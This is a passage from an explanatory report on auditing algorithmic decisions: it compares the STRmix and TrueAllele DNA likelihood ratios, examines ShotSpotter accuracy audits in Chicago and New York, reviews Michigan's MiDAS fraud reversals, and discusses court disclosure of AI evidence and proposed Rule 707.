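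For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a lawyer can't tell which one without looking up the law. Some of the hardest questions depended on a document the researchers hadn't supplied or a ruling issued after the models were trained. Asking more models without access to those sources wouldn't have helped with those questions.

### How DNA-mixture software produces a likelihood ratio

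Courts have more experience with competing programs in DNA analysis. As *Developments in forensic DNA analysis* explains, laboratories now often find mixed DNA, sometimes in tiny amounts, on objects that several people have handled. They examine about 20 places on the DNA, called loci, where people differ. A person normally has two variants at each locus, one from each parent, and an instrument shows each variant as a peak on a graph. In a mixture, the peaks of different people overlap. A weak contributor's peaks may be missing, and electronic noise may look like a peak.

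Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how strongly such a sample supports the claim that a particular person contributed to it. *When algorithms testify* names STRmix and TrueAllele as the most widely used programs. For a mixture of two people's DNA, the ratio is:

*probability of the peaks if the suspect and an unknown person contributed ÷ probability of the peaks if two unknown people contributed*

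An analyst usually tells the program how many people contributed, and the laboratory may also set a minimum height for peaks. The program then tries many combinations of variants that the contributors might have. It calculates how well each combination would explain the peaks, allowing for missing peaks and noise, and accounts for how common each variant is in the population. Finally, it multiplies the ratios from all the loci to get a combined result.

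A likelihood ratio below 1 favors the suspect. In one analysis of a drug package, two loci had ratios of 0.022 and 0.031. Their product is about 0.0007, which means the peaks at these two loci were roughly 1,500 times more probable if the suspect had not contributed DNA than if the suspect had.

### STRmix and TrueAllele on the same drug package

*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) compares the results of two programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, for DNA from a package in a federal drug possession case in California. STRmix calculated that the evidence was 24 times more probable if the defendant had not contributed DNA. TrueAllele's figure was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the population used for comparison. Both results favored the defendant, but they differed by a factor of at least 50,000.

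Such a gap could change the outcome of a case. Suppose other evidence made it 99% likely that the defendant's DNA was on the package. STRmix's ratio would lower that probability to about 80%, while TrueAllele's lowest figure would lower it to less than 0.01%. The case did not go to trial. The prosecutor dropped the more serious charge because of the DNA evidence, and the defendant accepted a plea agreement.

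Thompson, who had advised the prosecution, traced the difference to several modeling choices. The programs used different thresholds for peaks, different estimates of how much DNA each person had contributed, and different statistical methods. TrueAllele also applied what he called an ad hoc procedure at some loci.

The developers of both programs replied that the main difference was the input. In *Commentary on: Thompson WC*, TrueAllele's developer, Perlin, and his colleagues Butt and Wilson point out that STRmix used 24 peaks from 14 loci, while TrueAllele used 210 peaks from 21. The laboratory had set STRmix to ignore peaks below 40 units of fluorescence. When Perlin's team lowered that threshold to 10 units, STRmix favored the defendant by 4.8 million to 1, close to TrueAllele's lowest figure.

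This is good evidence that the threshold explains most of the gap. But Perlin and colleagues' claim that more data gave more information does not quite fit their results. STRmix's strongest ratio, 30.5 million to 1, came at a threshold of 20 units. Lowering the threshold to 10 units added smaller peaks but weakened the ratio, and some of those peaks may have been noise.

Kalafut, Curran and colleagues replied for the STRmix side in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023). They accept that different inputs should give different ratios. Laboratories set thresholds well above the noise because mistaking noise for DNA usually does more harm than missing a weak peak. TrueAllele's developers prefer to keep the small peaks and model the noise. Kalafut and colleagues reran STRmix at 25 units and got about 125,000 to 1 in the defendant's favor.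 They acknowledge that bringing the two programs' numbers closer together does not show that either is correct.

In their next test, they ran STRmix on the same peaks but set the number of contributors to three instead of two, and the ratio fell from 125,000 to 1 to 20 to 1. They saw no sign of a third person, so two was probably the right number for this sample. But if an analyst entered the wrong number in both programs, the programs might produce closely matching but misleading ratios.

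*New York v. Hillary* is a better example of programs that reached different conclusions. According to Kalafut and colleagues, STRmix produced a ratio of about 300,000 in favor of a match. In an email, Perlin wrote that TrueAllele had found no statistical support for a match between the suspect and scrapings from the victim's fingernails. Kalafut and colleagues suggest that different thresholds may again explain the difference. To decide which result to trust, a court would still need to know how each program performs on samples like this one.

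### Independent testing and *State v. Pickett*

Laboratories can measure that record by mixing DNA from known people and checking whether the program identifies them. According to *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, 31 laboratories tested STRmix on 2,825 mixtures and reported consistent performance. New York City's medical examiner's office (NYC OCME) tested a version of STRmix on known and mock samples before using it in cases. A laboratory's own tests are particularly useful because they cover its equipment and procedures, though a laboratory that has already bought the software has a stake in the results.

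TrueAllele's record depends more on its developer. Perlin and colleagues cite eight peer-reviewed validation studies, but Perlin, the developer, is an author of seven. One of the seven, *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014), compared TrueAllele with older methods in 72 criminal cases. Studies of real cases can show that a program extracts more information than a human analyst, but usually nobody knows for certain whose DNA was in the sample. More tests by people with no stake in the program would make the results easier to trust, though the developer's involvement doesn't make them wrong.

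STRmix has also performed similarly to EuroForMix, an open-source program. Their ratios for mixtures generally differed by less than a factor of ten, according to *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*. This agreement makes a simple programming error in either program less likely, because separate teams would have had to make errors with similar effects. The agreement is weaker evidence that the programs' shared assumptions are right.

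Prosecutors relied on TrueAllele in *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey murder case. The state's Appellate Division held that a defendant who shows a particular need for the program's source code can examine it before the court decides whether the program is reliable enough to use. The defendant can also examine records of the program's design, testing and bugs, but a protective order can stop the defense from revealing trade secrets.

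Access to the code would help settle some of the dispute over the drug package. Thompson called one of TrueAllele's procedures ad hoc, and Perlin and colleagues reply that it comes from a validation study. An expert with the code could see when TrueAllele applies the procedure and what happens without it. But reading the code cannot show how often the program is right about real mixtures, so courts also need tests on known samples.

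### Choosing a better second check

An agency will usually gain more from new data than from a second program. In the California case, the laboratory tested two drug packages and got similar results from both. Testing the second package guards against a mislabeled or contaminated sample from the first, which a second program would not detect. It does not guard against a flaw in the software, so a laboratory that can afford both should test a second item and use a second program.

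If no new data exist, a different method is the next best choice. To check a program that infers fraud from spending patterns, an agency could use one that only compares reported income with tax records. A second program that also relies on spending patterns may repeat the first one's mistake, such as flagging someone whose relative gives them money.

An ordinary lookup or calculation is often a better check than another AI system. If a language model calculates that a tenant owes $4,300, someone can add up the rent and payments in a spreadsheet. If the model's output cites a case, a lawyer can look it up. These checks always give the same answer for the same input. They can still be wrong if the records are wrong, but they do not repeat a language model's mistaken reasoning.

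An agency that still wants a second AI tool should test both tools on past cases with known answers. If each tool is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on two or three of 1,000 cases. If the second tool repeats 60% of the first's errors, both should be wrong on about 30. With only 100 cases, the agency would expect no joint errors in the first situation and about three in the second, which is too few to tell the difference reliably.

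A laboratory also needs to decide in advance what to do when the tools disagree. Thompson recommends that DNA analysts repeat an analysis at different thresholds to see whether the result changes. Kalafut and colleagues object that an analyst would then have several likelihood ratios and no good way to choose among them, and might look for the most convenient one. This danger is real, because if each of five settings had a 5% chance of wrongly implicating someone, and the errors were independent, there would be a 23% chance that at least one did. But Thompson's idea can work if the laboratory fixes the settings before it sees the suspect's profile, runs all of them and discloses every result.

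The benefits agency's rule might be that a disagreement between the two tools stops any penalty until an investigator has obtained payroll records. Staff should not use a third AI tool to break the tie, since it may make the same error as whichever tool is wrong.

The rule should also require investigators to check a random sample of the claims on which the tools agree, and every claim where acting on that agreement would stop someone's income. If investigators checked only the 400 disagreements in the benefits example, they would miss the 300 claims that both tools got wrong.

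## Auditing past determinations and correcting them

Nobody would find the 300 claims that both tools got wrong without going back to claims that had raised no alarm. An after-the-fact audit does this for a whole system. Suppose a benefits agency's program assessed 20,000 claims last year, flagged 1,000 as fraudulent and passed the other 19,000. An auditor could proceed in this order:

1. She defines the population as every claim the program assessed that year, including those that staff later changed. She counts claims rather than people, because one person may have several.
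2. She draws 300 flagged claims and 300 passed claims at random.
3. Before opening any file, she writes down what counts as fraud, which records can prove or disprove it, and who decides. The deciders should not have worked on the original claims.
4. She removes the program's answer from the files and shuffles the two groups together, so that the assessors can't tell which claims it flagged.
5. She calculates the error rate for each group with an interval, and counts separately the claims that nobody could resolve.
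6. She finds the cause of each error and reopens every case that it could have affected, including those outside the sample.

Agencies can easily neglect to audit claims that the program passed, because a claimant who got away with fraud won't complain. An audit that omits these claims can show how many people the program wrongly accused but not how much fraud it missed.

Suppose the assessors find that 60 of the 300 flagged claims, or 20%, were honest. A different random sample of 300 would have given a slightly different figure. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 25%, so the program probably accused between 160 and 250 honest claimants.

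If the assessors find no missed fraud in the 300 randomly chosen passed claims, the agency can report with 95% confidence that the program missed fraud in at most about 1% of the claims it passed. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 claims without an error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Among 19,000 passed claims, a 1% rate would mean 190 missed frauds. Dividing 3 by the number of cases checked gives approximately the same limit, so ruling out an error rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

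This calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the assessors spot every error. If they spot only half, the true error rate could be as high as about 2% even if they find no errors in 300 cases. Sampling only claims that led to complaints will probably overstate the error rate, and sampling only claims with complete files may understate it.

### Cases that nobody can resolve

Suppose police follow up 100 gunshot alerts. They confirm 13, show that 7 were false and find no evidence either way for the other 80. The share of correct alerts could be anywhere from 13%, if all 80 were false, to 93%, if all 80 were real shots. Following up 10,000 alerts in the same way wouldn't narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from missing evidence rather than a small sample.

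Of the 20 resolved alerts, 13 were correct, but that 65% rate probably doesn't hold for the 80 unresolved ones. A wounded man is easier to find than proof that a bang came from a firework, and a shot fired into the air may leave nothing officers can find in the dark. Police also tend to search harder when they already think a shooting occurred. The audit should therefore report the full range, from 13% to 93% correct, along with the counts of correct, incorrect and unresolved alerts.

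### From a bang to a police alert

ShotSpotter, a system sold by a company now called SoundThinking, has this problem on a large scale. Its sensors detect loud, sudden sounds, and an algorithm flags those that resemble gunfire. The system estimates where a sound came from by comparing the times and angles at which it reached several sensors. A company employee then listens to the recording, checks the waveform and how many sensors detected the sound, and accepts or changes the algorithm's classification. The employee dismisses most sounds. If the employee decides the sound was gunfire, the police receive an alert with a location and often the number of shots.

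According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, the company designed this review to take less than 60 seconds, and in June 2023 alerts reached the police an average of 43 seconds after the sound. The reviewer may well catch some of the algorithm's mistakes, but she hears the same sound, so a firework that sounds like a gunshot can fool both.

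The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers all 50,176 alerts that Chicago police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers' responses led to 4,556 reports of crimes that probably involved a gun. That is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. The Electronic Frontier Foundation mistakenly gave the 9% as a share of the smaller group, an easy error to make because the Inspector General's summary conflates the two groups.

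Neither percentage measures the share of alerts that were correct. The crimes counted include illegal gun possession, so an officer who answered a false alert and happened to find someone carrying an illegal gun would have added to the 4,556. The most common outcome code, "Other Police Service", covered 29,480 alerts and doesn't distinguish those set off by fireworks from those where officers searched and found nothing. The city's deputy inspector general said the report was not about technological accuracy. The company, SoundThinking, agrees. Its *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* describes the report as an audit of how police used the tool and adds that the data were incomplete.

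The Inspector General also found stop reports that mentioned how often alerts came from an area rather than any particular alert. Some officers seem to have treated a neighborhood's past alerts as a reason for suspicion, although police had confirmed few of them. A false alert could help justify stopping someone on the same street a month later.

New York's figures are more useful because the police there recorded disproved alerts separately. In June 2023, they responded to 940 alerts:

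| What officers concluded | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |

Under these definitions, between 13% and 95% of the alerts were correct. The Comptroller's auditors looked at eight months in all, and the confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20%. They chose the months by judgment, beginning with the one in which the system scored worst against its contract. They warned that the results were "not projectable" to other periods.

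The 13% may be too high even as a minimum. Police could count an alert as confirmed if they found a gun, bullets, video, a victim or a witness, but also if someone had called 911 to report a shooting. If a caller and the system both mistook a firework for a gunshot, the alert could therefore count as confirmed. Callers had reported 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings. The auditors could have removed this doubt by counting how many of those 89 also had physical evidence.

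A similar problem affects a 2016 Brookings Institution study that the Chicago report cites. The study found that residents of Washington, D.C., called 911 about only 12.4% of shots fired. But the researchers measured gunfire with ShotSpotter's own data, so any false alert would have looked like a shooting that nobody reported.

### Missing shell casings

The company responds to such figures by saying that missing shell casings do not prove there was no shot. New York's police made a similar point to the Comptroller and added that later investigation might confirm some alerts that officers could not confirm at the scene. The police don't record those later confirmations, so nobody can tell how many there are.

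The company is right about the casings, but its argument doesn't show that the alerts were correct either. Campus Safety Magazine's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021) reports the company's claim of 97% accuracy. In New York in June 2023, police disproved 5% of alerts, so at most 95% could have been correct. If 95% were correct, officers confirmed only about one in seven real shootings. If they normally confirm half of real shootings, only 26% of the alerts were correct.

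The dispute therefore depends largely on how often police find evidence when they search after a real shot. A city could estimate this by taking shootings it knows about from hospital records or clear video and counting how often the first officers on the scene found casings or bullet damage. This would be better than an assumption, but the estimate would probably be too high for other shots, since police search more carefully when someone is hurt.

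New York could also have investigated a random sample of the 771 unconfirmed alerts more thoroughly. Suppose detectives had followed up on 80 of them by returning in daylight, collecting video and speaking to neighbors. If they confirmed 30 as shots, disproved 20 and could not resolve 30, the possible share of real shots among all 940 alerts would narrow from 13–95% to about 44–74%, before allowing for sampling error. Detectives who chose the 80 most promising alerts would confirm more shots but learn much less about the other 691.

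New York's contract with the company measured something else. It required the company to meet a 90% target on this formula:

*alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings not detected + shootings wrongly dismissed)*

In Manhattan in January 2022, the company sent 102 alerts, failed to detect 18 known shootings and wrongly dismissed two, for a score of 84%. Another 100 alerts, all false, would have raised its score to 91%, enough to meet the target. The formula also leaves out missed shootings that no caller or officer reported.

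The Comptroller urged the city not to renew the contract without a better evaluation. Police disagreed, saying that the system gets officers to shootings faster and that losing it could endanger the public. The auditors found that in June 2023 officers reached the scene 98 seconds sooner after an alert than after a 911 call about outdoor shots. Police replied that this figure leaves out the time people take to call. A faster response may save a victim's life, but the city still needs to know how many times officers respond to fireworks for each victim they reach.

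In *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter*, published on the company's website, Bratton, Morial and Clark (2024) pointed to a 50% rise in shooting victims in one week compared with the year before. More shootings would make a reliable detector more valuable, but they don't show that ShotSpotter is reliable. The New York City Comptroller's office later refused to register an extension of the ShotSpotter contract, saying that the extension broke the city's procurement rules and repeating that the contract encouraged the company to over-report (*Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*).

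### What live-fire tests can settle

In a controlled live-fire test of a gunshot detection system, police fire guns at known times and places and check which shots the system reports. The testers know what happened, so they can tell whether each alert is correct. They can measure how many shots the system misses, how far off its locations are, and whether it performs worse near tall buildings or with small-caliber guns. If they also set off fireworks, they can measure how often the system mistakes them for gunshots. The company's reviewers should not know when a test is happening, or they may listen more carefully than usual.

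Such tests can't determine what share of alerts in everyday use are correct, because that also depends on how many other loud noises occur. Suppose a system reports 95% of test shots and mistakes 2% of fireworks for gunfire. In a month with 50 shots and 100 fireworks, it would produce about 48 correct alerts and two false ones, so about 96% would be correct. In a month with ten shots and 1,000 fireworks, it would produce about ten correct alerts and 20 false ones, so only about a third would be correct. A successful live-fire test therefore wouldn't refute New York's figures. A city needs both a live-fire test to find missed shots and follow-up of a random sample of everyday alerts to find false ones.

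### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency had an easier audit because it held a file on every person it had accused. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and punish benefit fraud. MiDAS followed fixed rules, called logic trees, and a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. But an agency that uses a more sophisticated program faces the same problems when it audits the results.

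MiDAS looked for discrepancies between what employers had paid people and what those people had claimed. When it found one, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Under the agency's rules, a claimant who didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by mail, had committed fraud. A claimant who chose certain answers had also committed fraud under those rules, even if she said that she hadn't meant to give false information. The program could not determine whether anyone had intended to deceive the agency.

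It then sent notices demanding repayment and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days or pay, it intercepted her tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of her wages. Patti Jo Cahoo's notice was for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. The agency had posted the questionnaire and notices to her online account, which she had largely stopped reading because she no longer claimed benefits.

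Many discrepancies came from averaging. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Dividing her $6,500 by 13 makes it look as if she earned $500 every week, including the eight when she earned nothing. Her weekly pay slips would have cleared her by showing that she was paid for only five weeks.

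Staff took part in many findings, but this was often a weak safeguard because they could apply the same logic trees. Their role is also hard to establish. In one plaintiff's case, an agency witness said that an examiner had made the decisions. But in the records, changes made within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. were labeled "batch", which marked automatic steps.

### The state's review

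The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. In a lawsuit settlement, it agreed to suspend collection on findings made under the automated system and to review them. Its staff eventually examined every finding that nobody had appealed, so the results have no sampling error. The published figures still differ a good deal:

| Review | Findings reviewed | Reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
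| 2016, automatic findings, partial | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| May 2017, findings with staff involvement, partial | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, automatic findings, complete | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| August 2017, findings referred to an investigator, complete | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |

The most quoted figure is the 93% reversal rate, which appeared in headlines such as that of Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The review behind it covered 22,427 of the roughly 53,600 cases then known and, according to an account by Michigan Building Trades, led to 20,965 reversals. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that staff chose the cases at random. If all 22,427 were among the 40,195 automatic findings in the complete review, the agency reversed only about 74% of the rest, and the early cases were a poor guide to the later ones despite their number.

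The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed 85% of its automatic fraud findings and 44% of those referred to an investigator, or about 70% overall, according to *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The error rate was lower when an investigator was involved, but we can't tell how much of the difference the investigators caused, because the program may have sent them the stronger cases. The agency still wrongly penalized thousands of people in cases that involved an investigator.

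The number of cases also kept changing. The state first counted about 53,600, then roughly 50,000 affecting 40,000 people. The final review covered 62,784 unappealed findings, and claimants had resolved another 4,955 through appeals. According to Government Technology, some of the findings concerned benefits paid as early as 2007. An auditor who selected cases by the year of the benefits instead of the date of the finding would have missed these.

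A fraud finding contains two claims, that the agency overpaid someone and that the person meant to deceive it. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases it had overpaid the claimant, but the claimant had not intended fraud. In other cases, the averaged wages turned out not to have been earned in the weeks claimed. It is therefore fair to say that the state wrongly found 70% of these people guilty of fraud, but not that 70% owed it nothing.

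Some reversals left open whether the original finding was correct. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of the 6,872 reversals in the interim review involved findings based on averaged quarterly wages, which the U.S. Department of Labor had disallowed for this purpose. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't.

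This was the right way to treat the claimants, because the state should not penalize anyone for fraud it can't prove. But it doesn't measure how many were innocent, because it assumes that all the claimants without weekly figures were. If all of them had committed fraud, the error rate in that review would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%. That is very unlikely, but an audit should report how many cases lack weekly figures.

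The review also covered only accusations, so it could not show how much fraud MiDAS had missed.

### Why appeal reversals are not an error rate

Michigan's state auditor reported in February 2016 that judges affirmed fraud in only 8% of appeals. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) restated this as a "92% error rate". The appeals were good evidence that something was badly wrong and should have led the agency to start its review sooner. But only about 7% of the findings in the final count had been appealed, and the agency later reversed about 70% of the rest.

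People who appeal are more likely than those who don't to believe they are right, to have pay slips or a lawyer, and to have received the notice in time. That tends to push the reversal rate above the true error rate. But some of the people with the strongest cases may never appeal, because they have moved or can't take a day off work for a hearing. Judges may also hear evidence that the agency didn't have, or change only part of a decision. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions, which covered much more than fraud.

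People challenging AI-assisted insurance denials have cited high reversal rates in the same way. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims, 20 patients appeal and 18 win. The reversal rate is 90%, but the appeals don't show whether the other 9,980 denials were right. The small number of appeals isn't evidence that the denials were sound either, since patients may give up or pay the bill themselves. To estimate how often the insurer is wrong, doctors who don't know its decisions could review 300 random claims, some approved and some denied.

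Appeals are still useful for finding the causes of errors. If several successful appeals involve averaged wages, an auditor should search for every finding that relied on averaged wages, without waiting for the affected claimants to appeal.

### Reopening cases and repaying people

Michigan had repaid $5.4 million by December 2016. In August 2017, it said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Many reversals required no refund because the state had not yet collected any money. In the interim review of cases with staff involvement, the state owed a refund in 13% of the reversals.

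Refunds did not cover other losses, such as those from an eviction. In a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants sought damages for the seizures. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), a judge gave it final approval on January 29, 2024. That was more than eight years after the agency turned off automatic fraud findings.

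MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that only 3,206 of the 8,205 people eligible for the settlement filed claims. The state's supreme court had limited the case in 2019 to people from whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015. After legal and other costs, the claimants shared about $13.2 million, and 969 of them received additional hardship awards for events such as bankruptcy. Their lawyer said that each would receive more than the state had seized. Someone whose tax refund the state had taken a month before the cutoff could get the money back through the agency's review but could not share in the settlement.

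A separate federal lawsuit against individual officials was less successful. In its 2023 decision, reproduced in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the appeals court held two supervisors immune. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took anything, and no earlier case had clearly established that these procedures were unlawful.

An agency that finds a systematic error should first stop collecting money and suspend other penalties, because each week of delay adds to the harm it must repair. It should then search all its records for other errors with the same cause, as Detroit agreed to do with old face-match cases. It also needs to tell other offices about the error. In January 2017, Michigan's agency was still opposing Cahoo's attempt to clear the debt in bankruptcy, about a month before she received the new decision on her case.

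Reaching people may be the hardest part of correcting past determinations. The agency mailed Kristen Mendyk a new decision in October 2016, and the post office returned it as undeliverable. The state had collected nearly $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages over the previous two years, so it could have asked her employer for her address.

If an agency knows whom it took money from and how much, it should repay them without requiring a claim. Claims make sense for losses the agency doesn't know about, such as an eviction, but a deadline and a form will exclude many of the same people who missed the original notice. When the agency withdraws a finding, it should also tell anyone it sent the finding to, such as a prosecutor or a credit bureau. For a gunshot alert, it should find any stop, search or charge that relied on the alert and tell the defense lawyer.

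### Who should do the audit

An auditor needs access to the evidence and no reason to prefer a particular answer. Few have both.

| Auditor | Access | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| The agency itself, as in Michigan | Complete files; staff can contact claimants and employers | To defend its past decisions and keep the money |
| A government watchdog, as in Chicago and New York | Police records and, in Chicago, the power to issue subpoenas; less knowledge of how the product works | Independent of the police and the company, though its head may have political aims |
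| An outside group, such as the MacArthur Justice Center | Often only public records | May represent people with a stake in the result |
| An expert the company invites | Potentially the product and its staff | May want the company to invite it again |

Michigan had a large financial incentive to let its findings stand. The fund that received penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, Michigan Public reported, and the legislature had just used $10 million of it to balance the budget. To its credit, the agency still reversed most of its findings, but it did so under pressure from a lawsuit, the federal labor department and a member of Congress. An agency under less pressure might have reviewed a few hundred favorable cases and stopped.

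The government auditors had limited access to ShotSpotter. Chicago's Office of Inspector General relied mainly on public records to explain how the system worked, and New York's police did not know exactly where the sensors were. New York University's Policing Project examined the system in 2019 at the company's request, but it studied privacy and did not determine how many alerts were correct.

The MacArthur Justice Center published its analysis of Chicago's alerts in a court brief supporting a criminal defendant, but its result was close to the Inspector General's. The Center found that 85.6% of police responses led to no criminal case report, and the Inspector General's figures, from a partly different period, imply about 87% for alerts with a recorded outcome. But both used the same city dispatch records, so neither could correct for evidence that officers never found or never recorded.

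A practical solution is to divide the work. A government watchdog or court-appointed expert should define the population, draw the random sample and write the definitions. Agency staff can then collect the pay slips or video, because they have the files and the legal authority. Outside assessors then decide each case without seeing the original result. The watchdog should publish all the counts, including unresolved cases, and check a few months later that the agency has repaid the people it wrongly penalized.

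## Testing an AI output in court

A defendant whose trial starts next month cannot wait for a watchdog's audit. Her lawyer has to challenge the AI output in her case, usually with less time and money than the people who rely on it.

### What the other side needs to see

Suppose prosecutors charge Mr. R., the roofer, with the pharmacy theft, and the police report explains only that "investigation identified" him. Unless someone tells his lawyer that the police used face recognition, she will ask about witnesses and fingerprints and never learn that there was a candidate list. Once she knows, she needs the full output, which would show that the software returned 40 people and the detective examined only 12.

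She also needs the input, which for a language model includes the instructions someone typed. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes an engineer whom 3M hired as an expert in a Texas lawsuit over a fatal explosion. About 350 pages of his ChatGPT history came out during his deposition, the sworn questioning before trial. He had asked the program to "show how 3M is 0% at fault", which nobody could have learned from his report. The jury put 30% of the fault on 3M, though we can't tell how much the chats affected that decision. In a federal case in Connecticut, *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a magistrate judge ordered one side to hand over its expert's prompts because they were part of her methodology. That order is on hold while the district judge reviews it.

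Error rates help only if they come from conditions like those in the case. Suppose a vendor tests its software on 9,500 sharp pictures and 500 blurred ones. The software gets 1% of the sharp ones wrong and 30% of the blurred ones. The vendor can truthfully report an overall error rate of about 2.5%, but if the pharmacy's camera took a blurred picture, the relevant error rate is 30%.

Finally, the lawyer needs a chance to rerun or retest the software. A rerun may not reproduce the original result, but it can show how much that result depended on someone's choices. For example, if she submits a frame from half a second later in the same video and Mr. R. drops from first place to thirtieth, the jury should hear about it.

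### *State v. Arteaga*

After a 2019 robbery at a store in West New York, New Jersey, state analysts ran a face search on a picture from surveillance video and found no match. Detectives then sent the footage to the New York City police. A detective there took a still from it, ran another search and offered Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two witnesses later picked him from photo lineups.

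Arteaga's lawyers asked for the name and version of the software, its source code and error rates, the original and edited pictures, the ranked candidate list with its scores, details of the database, and the analyst's qualifications. The trial judge refused. In June 2023, the state's Appellate Division reversed that decision in *State v. Arteaga*. It relied partly on *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 U.S. Supreme Court decision that requires prosecutors to disclose evidence favorable to the defense, and partly on its own ruling in *Pickett* on access to DNA software.

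Prosecutors can often resist such requests by arguing that nobody knows whether the records would help the defendant. The Appellate Division treated this uncertainty as a reason for disclosure, because the technology was new to the courts and nobody could judge the records without seeing them. For example, the first search found no match, which might suggest that Arteaga was the wrong man, or only that New Jersey's database had no photograph of him. His lawyers could not tell which without knowing what each database contained.

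The court also recognized that the records could help Arteaga challenge the witnesses and argue that someone else was guilty. Disclosure is therefore important even if prosecutors never mention the software to the jury. Suppose a candidate from a search has a 1 in 40 chance of being the culprit, and two witnesses independently pick him. If a juror gives each pick a likelihood ratio of 12, which suits an unrelated suspect, the probability of guilt rises to about 79%. With the lookalike's ratio of 1.5, it rises to only about 5%. A jury that doesn't know about the search has no reason to use the lower ratio.

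### Authentic, reliable and sufficient

A lawyer can lose an argument about whether an output is genuine and still win one about whether it is any good.

| Question | In the case against Mr. R. | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output authentic? | Is this the list that the software returned that day? | The log, a matching hash, the officer who ran the search |
| Is the method reliable? | Does the software usually find the right person in pictures this blurred? | Tests on known faces in similar pictures |
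| Is the evidence sufficient? | Does everything together prove that he was the thief? | The parking payment, the tattoo, any stolen goods |

A genuine printout can contain a wrong answer. Even when the method is reliable, its output can be admissible but too weak to prove the point alone. For example, a 1 in 40 chance is worth investigating, but it falls far short of the "more likely than not" standard for most civil claims, and even further short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The ruling in *Osorio* that an uncorroborated AI conclusion could not justify an arrest was about sufficiency, or whether the evidence was strong enough.

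Corroboration can make a case sufficient without making an unreliable method reliable. Suppose a detective throws a dart at a phone book, visits the man whose name it hits and finds stolen goods in his garage. The goods may convict him, and they have the same weight as if a neighbor had reported them. But if the prosecutor tells the jury that both the dart and the goods point to him, she is treating the dart as evidence, even though it was just as likely to hit his name if he was innocent as if he was guilty (a likelihood ratio of 1). A judge who allows this because the dart happened to be right also makes it easier to use the dart in the next case, where there may be no stolen goods.

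### Rules 901(b)(9) and 702

In American federal courts, Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to authenticate an output with evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". The judge need only decide that a reasonable jury could accept the evidence. Under Rule 902(13), the party can submit a written certificate instead of calling a witness.

Rule 702 is stricter, but it covers expert witnesses. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony:

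- will help the jury, or the judge if there is no jury;
- is based on sufficient facts or data;
- is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

For the pharmacy match, an expert might have to show that the picture was clear enough to search, that the software performs well on similar pictures, and that nobody had sharpened the picture in a way that made the thief look like someone else.

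A party might avoid all this by not calling an expert. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a face recognition program and has no idea how it works (*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

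### Proposed Rule 707

The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. Under the proposal, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same conclusion from a human would be expert testimony. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments such as thermometers. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting.

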